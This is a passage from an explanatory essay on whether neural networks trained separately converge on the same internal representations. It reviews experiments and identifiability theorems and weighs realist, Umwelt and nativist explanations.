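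The models were more alike on the problems that most of them got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). In mathematics the pattern was reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work similarly, while questions in science and common sense can be answered correctly in more ways.

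### Does the order of training matter?

Two networks can also be trained on the same data in different orders. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image networks that began with identical weights. One network in each pair learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same sequence. A network tends to forget earlier material when it trains only on something new, so without this last stage the two would have differed simply in what they had learned last.

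Mutlu counted a pair as matched in performance when both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Of 20 pairs, 16 reached this point. To measure the remaining effect of the order, Mutlu used

H = 1 − (CKA₁ + CKA₂) / 2,

where the two CKA scores come from two of the networks' layers and 0 means perfect agreement. The average for the matched pairs was 0.139, and the networks gave different answers to about 3% of the test pictures.

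More training did not remove the difference. In five pairs that trained together for 50,000 updates, five times as long as in the main experiment, H averaged 0.190. The effect also appeared when both stages used all ten digits, upright in one stage and on their sides in the other. Yet the two networks in a pair held nearly the same information about the digits. When Mutlu trained a new classifier on each network's activity, with 500 labelled examples of each digit, the average difference in accuracy was 0.09 percentage points.

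A score of 0.139 still means an average CKA of about 0.86, although we would expect two networks that sort the same ten digits correctly to share much of their similarity structure. The networks were also small and the task was easy, so we don't know how large the effect is elsewhere. The experiment does show that knowing a network's starting weights and everything it has seen may not be enough to predict its representations. This doesn't help the nativist much, because the order in which a learner meets things is part of its experience, not its endowment.

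### The same picture with different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presents a stronger challenge to the role of the data. It compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so running it on every point produces the whole picture. Drawing any neuron's activity as a picture in the same way makes it unusually easy to see how the network works.

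The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the site altered and recombined the networks that generated them to produce the next 15. Users did not have to aim for a particular picture. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull's network into layers without changing what it computed. They then gave the same layered architecture new random weights and used SGD to train it to reproduce the finished skull.

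The two pictures were practically identical, but the networks produced them differently. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared early and lasted through the layers, and different neurons corresponded to parts such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight could make the mouth open smoothly. In the SGD network, the two sides became symmetrical only in the final layer, and changing a weight distorted the skull incoherently. Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's representation "fractured", because it splits one regularity into several disconnected pieces, and "entangled", because features that should be independent affect each other. They call the Picbreeder network's representation "unified" and "factored".

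Kumar and colleagues think it unlikely that the SGD network has the same features as the Picbreeder network, only mixed differently over its neurons. A rotation can hide the likeness of two networks in a similar way. But many neurons in the SGD network had fine, irregular patterns that looked nothing like a skull. Changing many weights at once in random directions also distorted its picture, while the Picbreeder network kept producing sensible variations.

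Here the task and the data can't explain the difference, because the networks gave the same output for every possible input. The search procedures differed, but in several ways at once. SGD worked towards a fixed picture, while Picbreeder had no target and people's preferences guided every step. Kumar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to "conventional SGD" (SGD that trains a fixed architecture for a single objective). They expect other methods that optimise for one fixed goal to produce fractured representations too.

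A single picture is also very little for a network to learn, and there is little evidence from large models. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but gave ten as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese in all three trials. This might mean that it had separate ways of adding different things. Kumar and colleagues accept that such mistakes are harder to find in newer models, but argue that a model can be fractured inside without making them.

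Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, show that internal differences between networks with the same output can affect what happens when they learn something new. Their simplest example is y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. They built networks by hand in which changing one weight alters the slope on both sides, and trained others from scratch to produce the same V. They then repeatedly trained each network to change the slope and restore it, using only points on the right-hand side. The hand-built networks kept the left-hand side intact much better. Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage over networks trained by SGD to draw the same pictures. The advantage depended on the changes being compatible with the network's organisation, and too large a change of slope could destroy the symmetry.

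### Can gradient descent find the tidier solution?

Other researchers have looked for what would lead gradient descent to a less fractured solution. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points to the architecture. Picbreeder networks have few connections, arranged in particular ways. When Do and colleagues kept this wiring and retrained its weights from random values, gradient descent produced a partly orderly internal structure with a strong tendency towards symmetry, though it never recovered the original organisation.

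Do and colleagues also started with a densely connected network and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others, which reduced it from 5,477 weights to 343. The remaining neurons had clearer and more symmetrical patterns. To measure this, they changed one weight at a time and counted how often another AI model still recognised the picture. Networks reduced to the same size by three standard methods scored zero, so having few connections was not enough. The score also depended on the number of layers. It was highest at a particular number, which differed from picture to picture, and dropped quickly with more or fewer layers.

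Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, instead changed the objective. They trained a second network to compress and rebuild the activity of the first, and penalised the first for activity that the second could not rebuild. The first network then minimises

task error + λ × rebuilding error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Regular patterns are easier to compress than irregular ones, so the penalty favours regularity. Networks trained in this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular internals than a network of the same architecture trained without the penalty, and produced nearly the same picture.

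Lehman and Stanley co-wrote both the original paper and Sheppard's. The new result weakens the original paper's suggestion that an open-ended search like Picbreeder's might be necessary. But it supports the point that matters for the convergence argument, which is that the architecture and the objective can each change a network's internals while the data and the output stay almost the same.

The learning rule can also make networks alike when the data would allow them to differ. For example, a network trained to return its input unchanged could leave the input as it is at every layer, double it at one layer and halve it at the next, or use any other pair of operations that cancel out. All these solutions give exactly the right answers, so the data doesn't determine which one the network learns. Yet *Learning the identity* (2026) reports that, in simple networks, the randomness in SGD led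 to characteristic solutions from many different starting points, often with individual layers that changed the input considerably. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) shows that, in another class of simplified networks, SGD leads to the same representation, up to rotation and scale, even when the architectures and the form of the data differ. The learning rule could therefore contribute a lot to the agreement between networks with different data and architectures.

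### How much can be credited to the data?

The objective, the architecture and the learning rule can each affect what networks represent, so the convergence argument's second premise, that the likeness comes from the data and not from the networks' endowment, is too strong as stated. There is better support for the weaker claim that, among image networks of similar design that learn by gradient descent, the variety in the pictures helps to determine what the middle layers represent, including properties that the task doesn't require. Xie and colleagues' experiment supports this claim most directly, because they changed that variety and the representations changed with it.

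A better test of the premise would change the structure of the data much more. Researchers could make two artificial worlds that differ in which properties go together, and train networks with several architectures, objectives and learning rules in each. If the networks' concepts were organised similarly within each world but differently between the two, the data would best explain the likeness. If the same organisation appeared in both worlds, it would more likely come from something built into the networks, or from structure the two worlds still shared.

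## Does the data leave only one representation to learn?

Experiments on trained networks can't show whether the networks could have learned different representations, so theorists have studied simplified settings where they can prove which representation a learner will end up with. They call a representation identifiable if the data and some stated assumptions leave only one possibility, usually ignoring harmless differences such as a rotation. Some of these assumptions are about the data and others are about the learner, and if a proof needs assumptions about the learner, the data alone did not determine the representation.

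### Learning what occurs together

Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument for the Platonic representation hypothesis starts from a very simple world, a sequence of separate events. A network learns from pairs of observations of these events, such as photographs. The observations in a positive pair come from events close together in time, while those in a negative pair are drawn independently at random. The network learns to tell the two kinds of pair apart, which is a form of contrastive learning.

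Let P(a, b) be the probability that a positive pair consists of a and b, and let P(a) be how often a occurs overall. Separate draws produce the same pair with probability P(a)P(b). If a fraction q of the training pairs are positive, then by Bayes' rule the odds that a given pair is positive are

q P(a, b) / ((1 − q) P(a) P(b)).

The network gives its answer through the inner product of its two representations, and training pushes this towards the logarithm of the odds. A network that learns the task perfectly therefore has

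f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant.

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of a and b. It is zero if a and b occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. Suppose gulls make up 10% of observations and waves 20%. By chance, the pair would occur 2% of the time. If it occurs 6% of the time, the PMI is log 3, or about 1.1.

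Suppose that a second network reads captions, and that each event has exactly one caption, unique to it. The caption for the gull then occurs exactly when the photograph of the gull would. The probabilities are therefore the same, and so are the PMI values. Both networks learn the same table of inner products, up to a constant, so they have the same similarity structure.

The argument depends on this one-to-one match. Suppose sparrows also make up 10% of observations but occur with waves only 0.4% of the time. In the photographs, the PMI of sparrows and waves is log 0.2, or about −1.6. If the captions call both birds "bird", the text network has only one PMI for both. "Bird" makes up 20% of captions and occurs with waves 6.4% of the time, compared with the 4% expected by chance, so its PMI with waves is about 0.5. More training won't fix this, because the captions don't distinguish gulls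 from sparrows. Real captions don't meet the one-to-one condition, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge.

The derivation also works only if inner products can reproduce the table of PMI values, which they cannot do for every table. Huh and colleagues proved that this is possible for some tables, but their proof assumes a demanding condition. Among other things, no two different events may occur together more often than chance, so the proof doesn't cover data in which gulls and waves tend to appear together. They call the condition somewhat strict and expect that others can relax it, since networks could converge without matching the PMI exactly.

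Besides these assumptions about the data, the derivation assumes that both learners have this contrastive objective, count the same events as close in time, and are flexible enough to reach the best solution. A learner with a different objective could learn different similarities from the same world.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They counted which colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, calculated the PMI of each pair, and arranged the colours so that pairs with a high PMI were close together. They also arranged 20 colour words by their distances in language networks. Both arrangements roughly matched a standard map of how similar the colours look to people.

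### Three pressures towards agreement

The derivation covers only one of the many ways real networks learn. Huh and colleagues proposed three reasons why networks might converge more generally. The first is that networks increasingly learn many tasks at once. Each task rules out some representations, so fewer are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten. The second is that large networks can get closer to the best representation, if there is one, while small networks may be unable to express it and may settle on different approximations. The third is a bias towards simplicity. A large network could fit its data in many convoluted ways, but deep networks tend to find simple fits, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with size.

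The first of these comes mainly from what the network has to learn, while capacity and simplicity bias are properties of the network itself. Huh and colleagues included simplicity bias because they recognised that two networks can compute the same function and still represent its inputs differently.

### The same answers from different representations

Even a two-layer linear network shows how large this difference can be. The network multiplies its input by a table of weights, W₁, to get the hidden representation, then multiplies that by a second table, W₂, to get its output. Suppose its task is to return each of three inputs unchanged: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1).

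In network 1, W₁ multiplies the first number by 10 and the second by 0.1. In network 2, W₁ multiplies the first number by 0.1 and the second by 10. In both networks, W₂ undoes this scaling. A balanced network multiplies both numbers by 1 in each layer.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Balanced network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden representation of A | (10, 0) | (0.1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Hidden representation of B | (0, 0.1) | (0, 10) | (0, 1) |
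| Hidden representation of C | (10, 0.1) | (0.1, 10) | (1, 1) |
| Distance from C to A | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Distance from C to B | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared weights | 200.02 | 200.02 | 4 |

C is very close to A in network 1 but very close to B in network 2, and the two networks have a CKA score of only about 0.25. Yet all three networks give the same output for every possible input, so more examples of the task could not distinguish between them.

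Adding more tasks wouldn't narrow down the solutions here either. Every hidden layer in the table keeps all the information in the input, so with a suitable second layer each could serve any other task that a linear network can do. Extra neurons would only add more solutions. A preference for small weights, however, does determine the distances between inputs in the hidden layer. If a first-layer weight is a, the second-layer weight that undoes it is 1/a, and their squares add up to a² + 1/a². This sum is smallest when a = 1, where it equals 2, so the smallest possible total for the network's two pairs of weights is 4. Rotating the balanced network's hidden layer, and adjusting the second layer to match, also gives a total of 4, but rotation doesn't change any of the distances.

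Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every solution of this kind of network for any dataset, provided the hidden layer is wide enough. They assumed nothing about how the network learns. In general, the solutions allow almost any similarity structure in the hidden layer. For example, they took a network that places items in a hierarchy and chose weights that arrange the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant, without changing any of the network's answers.

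Either of two requirements removes this freedom. The first is to minimise the sum of the squared weights, as in the example. The second is to minimise the squared activity of the hidden layer together with the squared weights of the second layer. Each lets the data determine the whole similarity structure, but the two structures usually differ. In the example, the inner product of A and B is 0 under the first requirement and about −0.21 under the second. So the data can determine a similarity structure once the learner has a rule for choosing among solutions, but the rule doesn't come from the data.

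Braun and colleagues then found that a learner needs such a rule to cope with noise in its weights. This requirement leads to the solution with minimal hidden activity and second-layer weights. In network 1, for instance, a second-layer weight of 10 magnifies any disturbance in the neuron it reads from. A learner does not need such a rule to cope with noise in its inputs or to do well on new data, since the best solutions for new data leave the similarity structure as free as before. Braun and colleagues suggest that brains and artificial networks may share representations because both benefit from being robust to noise in their weights. They describe this as an inductive bias, not a general principle.

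Much of this freedom remains in nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, starting from small weights, and images of the same digit came to produce similar hidden activity. They then altered the network so that its hidden activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted class for any training image. Ordinary training had not produced this solution, so something about the learner or the learning process must keep networks away from such solutions.

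### The same data in different units

A penalty on large weights selects the balanced network only because all the networks receive the same numbers. Suppose the first number is a length in metres and another network receives it in centimetres. A then arrives as (100, 0) and C as (100, 1), but the network still has to give its answer in metres. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, by Liu Ziyin and Isaac Chuang, gives a formula for the hidden representations under weight decay, the usual form of this penalty. By that formula, A, B and C become (10, 0), (0, 1) and (10, 1), so C is ten times closer to A than to B. If the second number is in centimetres instead, C is closer to B. Weight decay can therefore give two networks different similarity structures when their data differ only in units.

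Ziyin and Chuang explain why SGD without weight decay removes this dependence in deep linear networks. To a first approximation, SGD's finite, random steps work like a penalty on the average squared size of the weight corrections computed from individual examples. Enlarging one layer's weights and shrinking the next layer's to compensate leaves the output unchanged, but it makes the corrections to the first layer smaller and those to the second larger. The penalty is lowest at one balance between the two. At that balance, the hidden representations stay the same if the inputs are expressed in different units or recoded in any other reversible linear way. Most solutions that fit the data equally well lack this property.

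The theorem first appeared in *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which also reports a test with six-layer networks. Each network learned from images of digits with a different random transformation applied to the pixels, and their hidden layers still came to match. Both papers point out that none of Huh and colleagues' three pressures explains the match, because all the competing solutions compute the same function with the same capacity. The learning rule determines which solution the networks reach.

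The theorem assumes that both networks learn from the same examples in reversible encodings, and that each correct answer is a linear function of the example plus random noise. It also assumes that each network is linear, is trained using SGD with very small steps and no weight decay, and reaches a best solution. Ziyin and Chuang list several ways the result can fail. If learning is perfectly smooth, without SGD's random steps, the representations depend on the starting weights. They can also differ if each network receives some information that the other does not. Weight decay breaks the result too, and it is common in practice, including in the networks Balestriero and LeCun trained.

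Recoding the correct answers also breaks the result, although recoding the inputs does not. This matters when comparing image networks with language models, which learn to produce quite different outputs. Unlike real networks, the linear ones end up with the same representation in every hidden layer, even within one network, because the middle layers barely change it. Kornblith and colleagues could match layers of real networks by depth almost without error, which would be impossible if all the layers were alike.

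### How much the outputs settle

The representation just before the output can vary less than the hidden layer in the example. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved this in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) for a large family of networks that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. These networks assign a list of numbers f(x) to an input x, such as the text so far, and another list g(y) to each possible output y, such as the next word. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)).

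Suppose that a second network, with lists f′ and g′, always gives exactly the same probabilities. In each network, divide the probability of one word, y₁, by that of another, y₂. The factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1 cancels, and taking logarithms gives

(g(y₁) − g(y₂)) · f(x) = (g′(y₁) − g′(y₂)) · f′(x).

Every pair of words gives an equation like this. If f(x) consists of M numbers, then M pairs of words are enough to solve for it, as long as their difference vectors point in independent directions. The solution has the form

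f(x) = A f′(x),

where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input. Roeder and colleagues call the requirement for enough independent directions the diversity condition. It takes at least M + 1 possible outputs, and GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, far more than it has dimensions. In experiments, the representations of separately trained networks came closer to this linear relationship with more data, larger networks and longer training.

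The theorem relies on the data for the probabilities and a wide enough range of outputs. It also assumes that both learners calculate probabilities in this way, use the same number of dimensions and match each other's probabilities exactly.

Even then, A can be any invertible matrix. It could multiply one dimension by 0.01 and another by 100, which is what turns network 1's hidden layer into network 2's in the example. Two language models could therefore satisfy the theorem and still differ in which texts they represent as most alike. Balestriero and LeCun find the same limit for next-word prediction, which they say fixes a representation "at best up to an invertible linear map, not a rotation".

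The need for an exact match is another weakness, as Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*. Suppose two networks each arrange ten classes of picture around a circle, but one puts cats next to dogs and the other puts cats next to trucks. If the lists g(y) contain large enough numbers, both networks give nearly all the probability to the right class, and the order around the circle affects only the tiny probabilities of the wrong ones. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two networks' probabilities can be arbitrarily close, by a standard measure, even when no linear map comes close to turning one representation into the other. They also found networks trained on CIFAR-10 that performed about equally well but had substantially different representations, apparently for a similar reason.

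Closeness does guarantee similar representations if we measure it more strictly, using logarithms of the probabilities so that unlikely answers count too. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer by this stricter measure and had more similar representations. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) continues this work but also covers only the representation just before the output. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends identifiability to internal layers and reports that they can be nearly identifiable up to rigid transformations, which preserve distances. But Braun and colleagues' networks compute the same function even though the distances between hidden representations differ greatly from one network to another. Any theorem that fixes those distances must therefore assume something that excludes such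 networks.

### Finding the separate factors

Two networks can place inputs at the same distances from one another and still divide the world into different factors. Many researchers have hoped that networks could learn from unlabelled data representations in which each dimension stands for one factor, such as size or brightness. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without further assumptions.

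A simple case shows why. Suppose that pictures differ only in size s and brightness b, which vary independently and both follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. Now define two other quantities,

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2.

The new factors u and v also vary independently and follow the same bell curve. Choosing u and v at random and calculating size and brightness from them would produce the same pictures, equally often. The pictures therefore contain no evidence that size and brightness are the real factors and that u and v are mixtures. Locatello and colleagues proved that any two or more independent continuous factors, whatever their distribution, have infinitely many such alternatives in which every new factor depends on all the old ones.

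The data are assumed to be unlabelled observations generated from independent factors. To single out size and brightness, a learner needs either an inductive bias that suits the data or extra information such as labels. Locatello and colleagues also trained over 12,000 networks with methods designed to separate factors, and found no reliable way to identify the successful ones without labels.

This is a bigger problem for the convergence argument than for similarity structure, because going from s and b to u and v leaves every distance between pictures unchanged. Two networks could therefore represent exactly the same similarities between pictures while only one of them has a dimension for brightness.

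### The theorem on joint-embedding networks

In their October 2026 theorem, Balestriero and LeCun sought agreement only up to a rotation, so they did not need to identify separate factors. The theorem concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), such as the text network they trained on different descriptions of the same scenes. The person training a JEPA chooses pairs of inputs to treat as two views of the same thing, and the network learns to represent the inputs in each pair similarly. A second term in the training objective forces the representations to vary, because otherwise the network could represent every input identically.

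Their idealised world has a finite number of states. An image network receives each state as a picture and a text network receives it as a caption, and each state matches exactly one picture and one caption, and vice versa. If the two networks' training pairs connect the same states equally often, the networks are solving the same problem written in different symbols. If that problem has only one solution, up to rotation, both networks must find it. The same reasoning works for any number of modalities.

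To see when there is only one solution, suppose a world has three equally common states, a canary, a robin and a salmon. The network gives each state one number, and the three numbers must have mean 0 and variance 1. Here are two possibilities.

| | Canary | Robin | Salmon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution f | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Solution g | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |

Suppose training sometimes pairs a canary with a robin, but never pairs either with a salmon. Solution f has a large error on the canary-robin pairs and g has none, so g is the best solution, and only its sign is arbitrary. In general, the pairs form a network of links between states, and a JEPA with k dimensions learns the k patterns that change least along the links. The solution is unique if the last pattern it keeps changes clearly less along the links than the first one it drops. Balestriero and LeCun proved this for a JEPA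 whose dimensions must be uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Li (2026) objected in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* that the gap can disappear in the case that motivates the theorem. If the two views always show the same state, training matches canaries only with canaries and robins only with robins. Solutions f and g then both have zero error, as does any other assignment with the right average and variance, even though f puts the canary and the robin farther apart than any other pair and g treats them as identical. Li calculated that with 60 states and 8 dimensions, the set of equally good solutions has 436 dimensions, while rotations of any one solution account for only 28.

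Li does not dispute the algebra. Balestriero and LeCun's formal statement also allows pairs of different but related states, and then there can be a gap, but the data or the trainer must supply links such as the one between canaries and robins. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that real observations omit information, that none of their experiments exactly meets the theorem's conditions, and that training on a finite sample relies on the network's inductive bias. That bias might favour g over f even when the pairs do not, for instance if canaries and robins look alike to the network.

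Their experiments also used a different method to make the representations vary, which pushes them towards a bell-shaped distribution. They assumed, without proof, that the solution is still unique under this objective. *Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026) constructs cases in which it isn't. One has two scenes with two views of each. A network that gives both views of a scene the same output can produce at most two distinct values, which fit a bell curve poorly. Separating the views improves the fit, and with Xu's settings this outweighs the penalty for treating views of the same scene differently. The lowest possible total error is at least 0.418 if the network gives both views the same output and at most 0.369 if it doesn't. Under this objective, every best solution therefore preserves a difference that the pairs were supposed to remove. Swapping the outputs for the two views of a separated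 scene gives an equally good solution that is not a rotation of the first, so there is no single answer.

Balestriero and LeCun's experiments show how much the choice of pairs matters. They trained text networks of the same size on the same captions and compared each with a separately trained image network, using the nearest-neighbour score with k = 10. The score was 0.062 when the pairs were different captions of one photograph, 0.047 when they were altered versions of one caption, and 0.042 when the network was trained on next-word prediction instead. Chance would give 0.010. They found a similar effect for images. DINOv2, which learns from different crops of one photograph, agreed more with a network trained on crops of single video frames (0.144) than with one trained on different frames of the same clip (0.132).

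The pairs also add information that the captions alone don't contain, because someone has to know which captions describe the same photograph. For the large collection of web images, two of the three texts for each image came from an automatic captioner trained on images and text together. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced those two texts with a paraphrase of the original text, written without access to the image, agreement with DINOv2 on the Wikipedia items fell from 0.107 to 0.060.

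## Do the networks share the world, or a human view of it?

Even if the data explain much of what separately trained networks have in common, the convergence argument still depends on its third premise, that the structure of the data is the structure of the world. But networks learn from texts that people wrote and photographs that people took. Two networks could learn the same concept of a dog because dogs really are a distinct group, or because both have learned how people see and sort animals. The second possibility helps the nativist, because innate human concepts could have shaped the data.

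### One world behind the data

The Platonic representation hypothesis favours the first explanation. Like convergent realism, to which Huh and colleagues relate it, it assumes that the world has a structure independent of what anyone thinks. That structure would explain why separate inquirers agree. If two astronomers who have never met draw the same map of the Moon's craters, the obvious explanation is that both were looking at the Moon.

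John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a similar idea called the natural abstraction hypothesis. He suggests that a small amount of information is usually enough to predict what matters about a physical system from a distance. He also suggests that these summaries correspond to ordinary human concepts, and that many different kinds of learner would arrive at roughly the same ones.

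Wentworth makes this more precise with the idea of a natural latent, a quantity that meets two conditions. We can work it out from any one part of a system, and once we know it, the parts are approximately independent of one another. The temperature of a tank of still water is a rough example. A thermometer gives the same reading at either end, and once we know the temperature, we learn nothing more about the jostling of the molecules at one end from the jostling at the other. A theorem shows that learners with different internal models of the same data can translate such quantities into one another's terms.

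The theorem doesn't show that there is a natural latent for dogs, or that every capable learner would find it. It also assumes the learners have the same data. A learner that can't sense heat might never learn the concept of temperature.

Huh and colleagues' mathematics does not settle the question either. They usually describe the events behind the data as states of the world at particular times, but they add that an event can be any variable that indexes the observations, with no further physical meaning. Their derivation would therefore also hold if what the photographs and captions had in common was a human selection from the world.

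The astronomers' maps illustrate the difficulty. Neither shows the far side of the Moon, because both astronomers drew the Moon from Earth. The maps are accurate, but we need the shared viewpoint to explain what they include.

### Agreement between similar points of view

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) argues that networks agree because they share viewpoints. On this hypothesis, an animal's Umwelt, or perceptual world, determines what the animal represents. The Umwelt depends on constraints such as the animal's senses, body, goals and surroundings. A network also has an Umwelt, which depends on its architecture, objective and training data. The hypothesis predicts that systems agree to the extent that their constraints overlap.

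Since both sides expect some agreement, Bosch and colleagues focus on the differences. They read their opponents as accepting the Anna Karenina scenario and therefore treating any difference as a flaw or noise. They reply that many differences are systematic and useful.

Their clearest evidence comes from other species. The mantis shrimp has sixteen types of light receptor, while people have three. Bees see ultraviolet but not red, so they notice markings on flowers that are invisible to us. Bogong moths have visual neurons that act as a star compass. Species in overlapping environments also differ in such ways, so the environment alone can't explain the differences.

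Bosch and colleagues find similar differences between individuals. Some people are born colour-blind. Learning to read, or playing a lot of Pokémon as a child, may create a new specialised region in the brain. Networks also differ systematically from people. Most image networks rely heavily on texture to recognise objects, whereas people rely more on overall shape.

It isn't clear how much of this counts against realism. A bee and a person can represent the same flower differently and both be accurate, because the flower has both ultraviolet markings and red petals. Huh and colleagues had already allowed that representations may differ when systems have different information or narrow tasks, so the evidence from other species counts mainly against a stronger claim than theirs. Some differences also fit the Umwelt hypothesis badly because they can't be adaptations. For example, Bosch and colleagues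 include the effects of random starting weights among the systematic differences between networks.

Bosch and colleagues also concede that some representations may be universal. Sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal a solid object in an animal's path, so perhaps every animal represents such objects. They would explain this by constraints that all animals happen to share, without assuming one best model of the world. But in this example the shared constraint is that the world contains solid objects, which is also how a realist would explain it.

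The Umwelt hypothesis is more persuasive about the networks that researchers have compared. People took the photographs, mostly in places where people live and of things that interested them. People named the categories and wrote the captions, and engineers borrowed some features of common architectures from human vision. The networks may therefore all belong to one cluster with a human Umwelt. If so, their agreement is little evidence about what a system outside that cluster would learn.

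In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that representations from text, pictures, sound and brain recordings share a geometry, but they reject the Platonic explanation. The shared geometry might come from the algorithms that produce the representations, from how human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, where all the data originate. The last explanation conflicts less with realism than the other two, because a network that had learned about conditions on Earth would have learned about the world, although only a small part of it.

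### Where does the layout of colour come from?

Colour is a good test case because we know a lot about what human eyes contribute. A surface reflects a certain proportion of the light at each wavelength, but the eye reduces this to the responses of three types of receptor. Two surfaces that reflect light differently can therefore look identical.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) examined how much a language model can learn from text about which colours look alike to people. They measured similarity using CIELAB, a standard three-dimensional map in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. They took the 18 words that people had used most often to name 330 colour samples and put them into simple sentences about objects that come in many colours, such as skirts. They checked whether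 words for similar colours had similar representations in the model.

The models recovered part of the layout. At its best layer, BERT had a rank correlation of 0.24 with CIELAB on these sentences. Given two pairs of colours, the pair that was more alike in BERT was also more alike in CIELAB about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones, and warm colours matched better than cool ones. Simple counts of which words occur near each colour word gave correlations of 0.11 to 0.17, so some of the layout is present in the word statistics. The match was coarse. In both BERT and CIELAB, violet was close to purple and pink and far from olive and grey, but the finer ordering within such groups did not consistently match.

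Huh and colleagues found a similar layout in photographs. They treated each colour as a separate label, so the layout came only from which colours occur close together, not from any similarity between pixel values.

A realist can explain this pattern by the way surfaces and light behave. Neighbouring points in a photograph often belong to the same object under slightly different light, so similar colours should often occur together. But the camera has already reduced the light at each point to three numbers, because its makers designed it for human eyes. Two surfaces that look the same to people will usually look much the same in a photograph, even if they reflect light differently, and counting which colours occur together cannot recover that difference. The layout therefore seems to depend both on which colours occur together in the world and on which differences in light human eyes register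 as differences in colour, sometimes by way of cameras.

A stricter comparison suggests that a capable model can get closer to human judgement than standard measurements of colour do. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) compared judgements of the similarity of 93 colours from people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and tried to match the colours using only the pattern of similarities, without labels. In the published version, GPT-4's colours matched those of people with typical colour vision in 91.4% of cases, and GPT-3.5's in 11.8%.

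Distances between colours gave a match of only 5.4% when measured using the three numbers that a screen uses for each colour, and only 4.3% when measured in CIELAB. Yet both sets of distances correlated fairly well with people's judgements, at 0.60 and 0.71 respectively. This suggests that GPT-4 had learned the human pattern of similarities in some detail, though not necessarily from text alone, because its training apparently included pictures.

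The language of the text can make a difference too. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* reports that GPT-4, given the same numerical colour codes, divided the colours into different categories in Russian and English. The physical colours can't explain this difference. But the language may affect only how GPT-4 names colours, not how similar it represents them as being.

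### What text leaves out about the senses and the body

If text carries a human view of the world, it may carry only the parts that people write about. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. People had already rated the words on 18 scales, and the researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. Seven scales covered qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word's meaning is. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through each sense, and five measured how much they experience it through actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or feet.

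People don't agree perfectly about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues checked whether a model agreed with a person about as well as another person would. The models met this standard in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for actions. All six successes on the senses and actions were GPT-4's.

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from pictures as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. The ratings improved most on the scales most closely related to vision, both from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and from PaLM to Gemini. We should expect this if pictures supplied something that text had left out. However, each company's two models also differed in other ways, and outsiders know little about how the companies trained them.

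All four models are now old, and a later experiment suggests that their ratings were poor partly because they failed to use what they had learned. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave GPT-4o-mini further training on human ratings. They compared the pattern of similarities in its ratings of English words with the human pattern. The correlation rose from 0.192 to 0.724 after training on English ratings, and to 0.577 after training on Dutch ones.

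Training on the Dutch ratings, which covered only the senses, also raised the correlation for actions from 0.105 to 0.345. The model never saw ratings for actions, so it can't have copied them. It may have learned from text how actions relate to the senses, such as that people usually touch the things they handle. But training it to answer questions about the senses, instead of giving ratings, helped very little. So the improvement seems to depend on people showing the model how to give the ratings they want.

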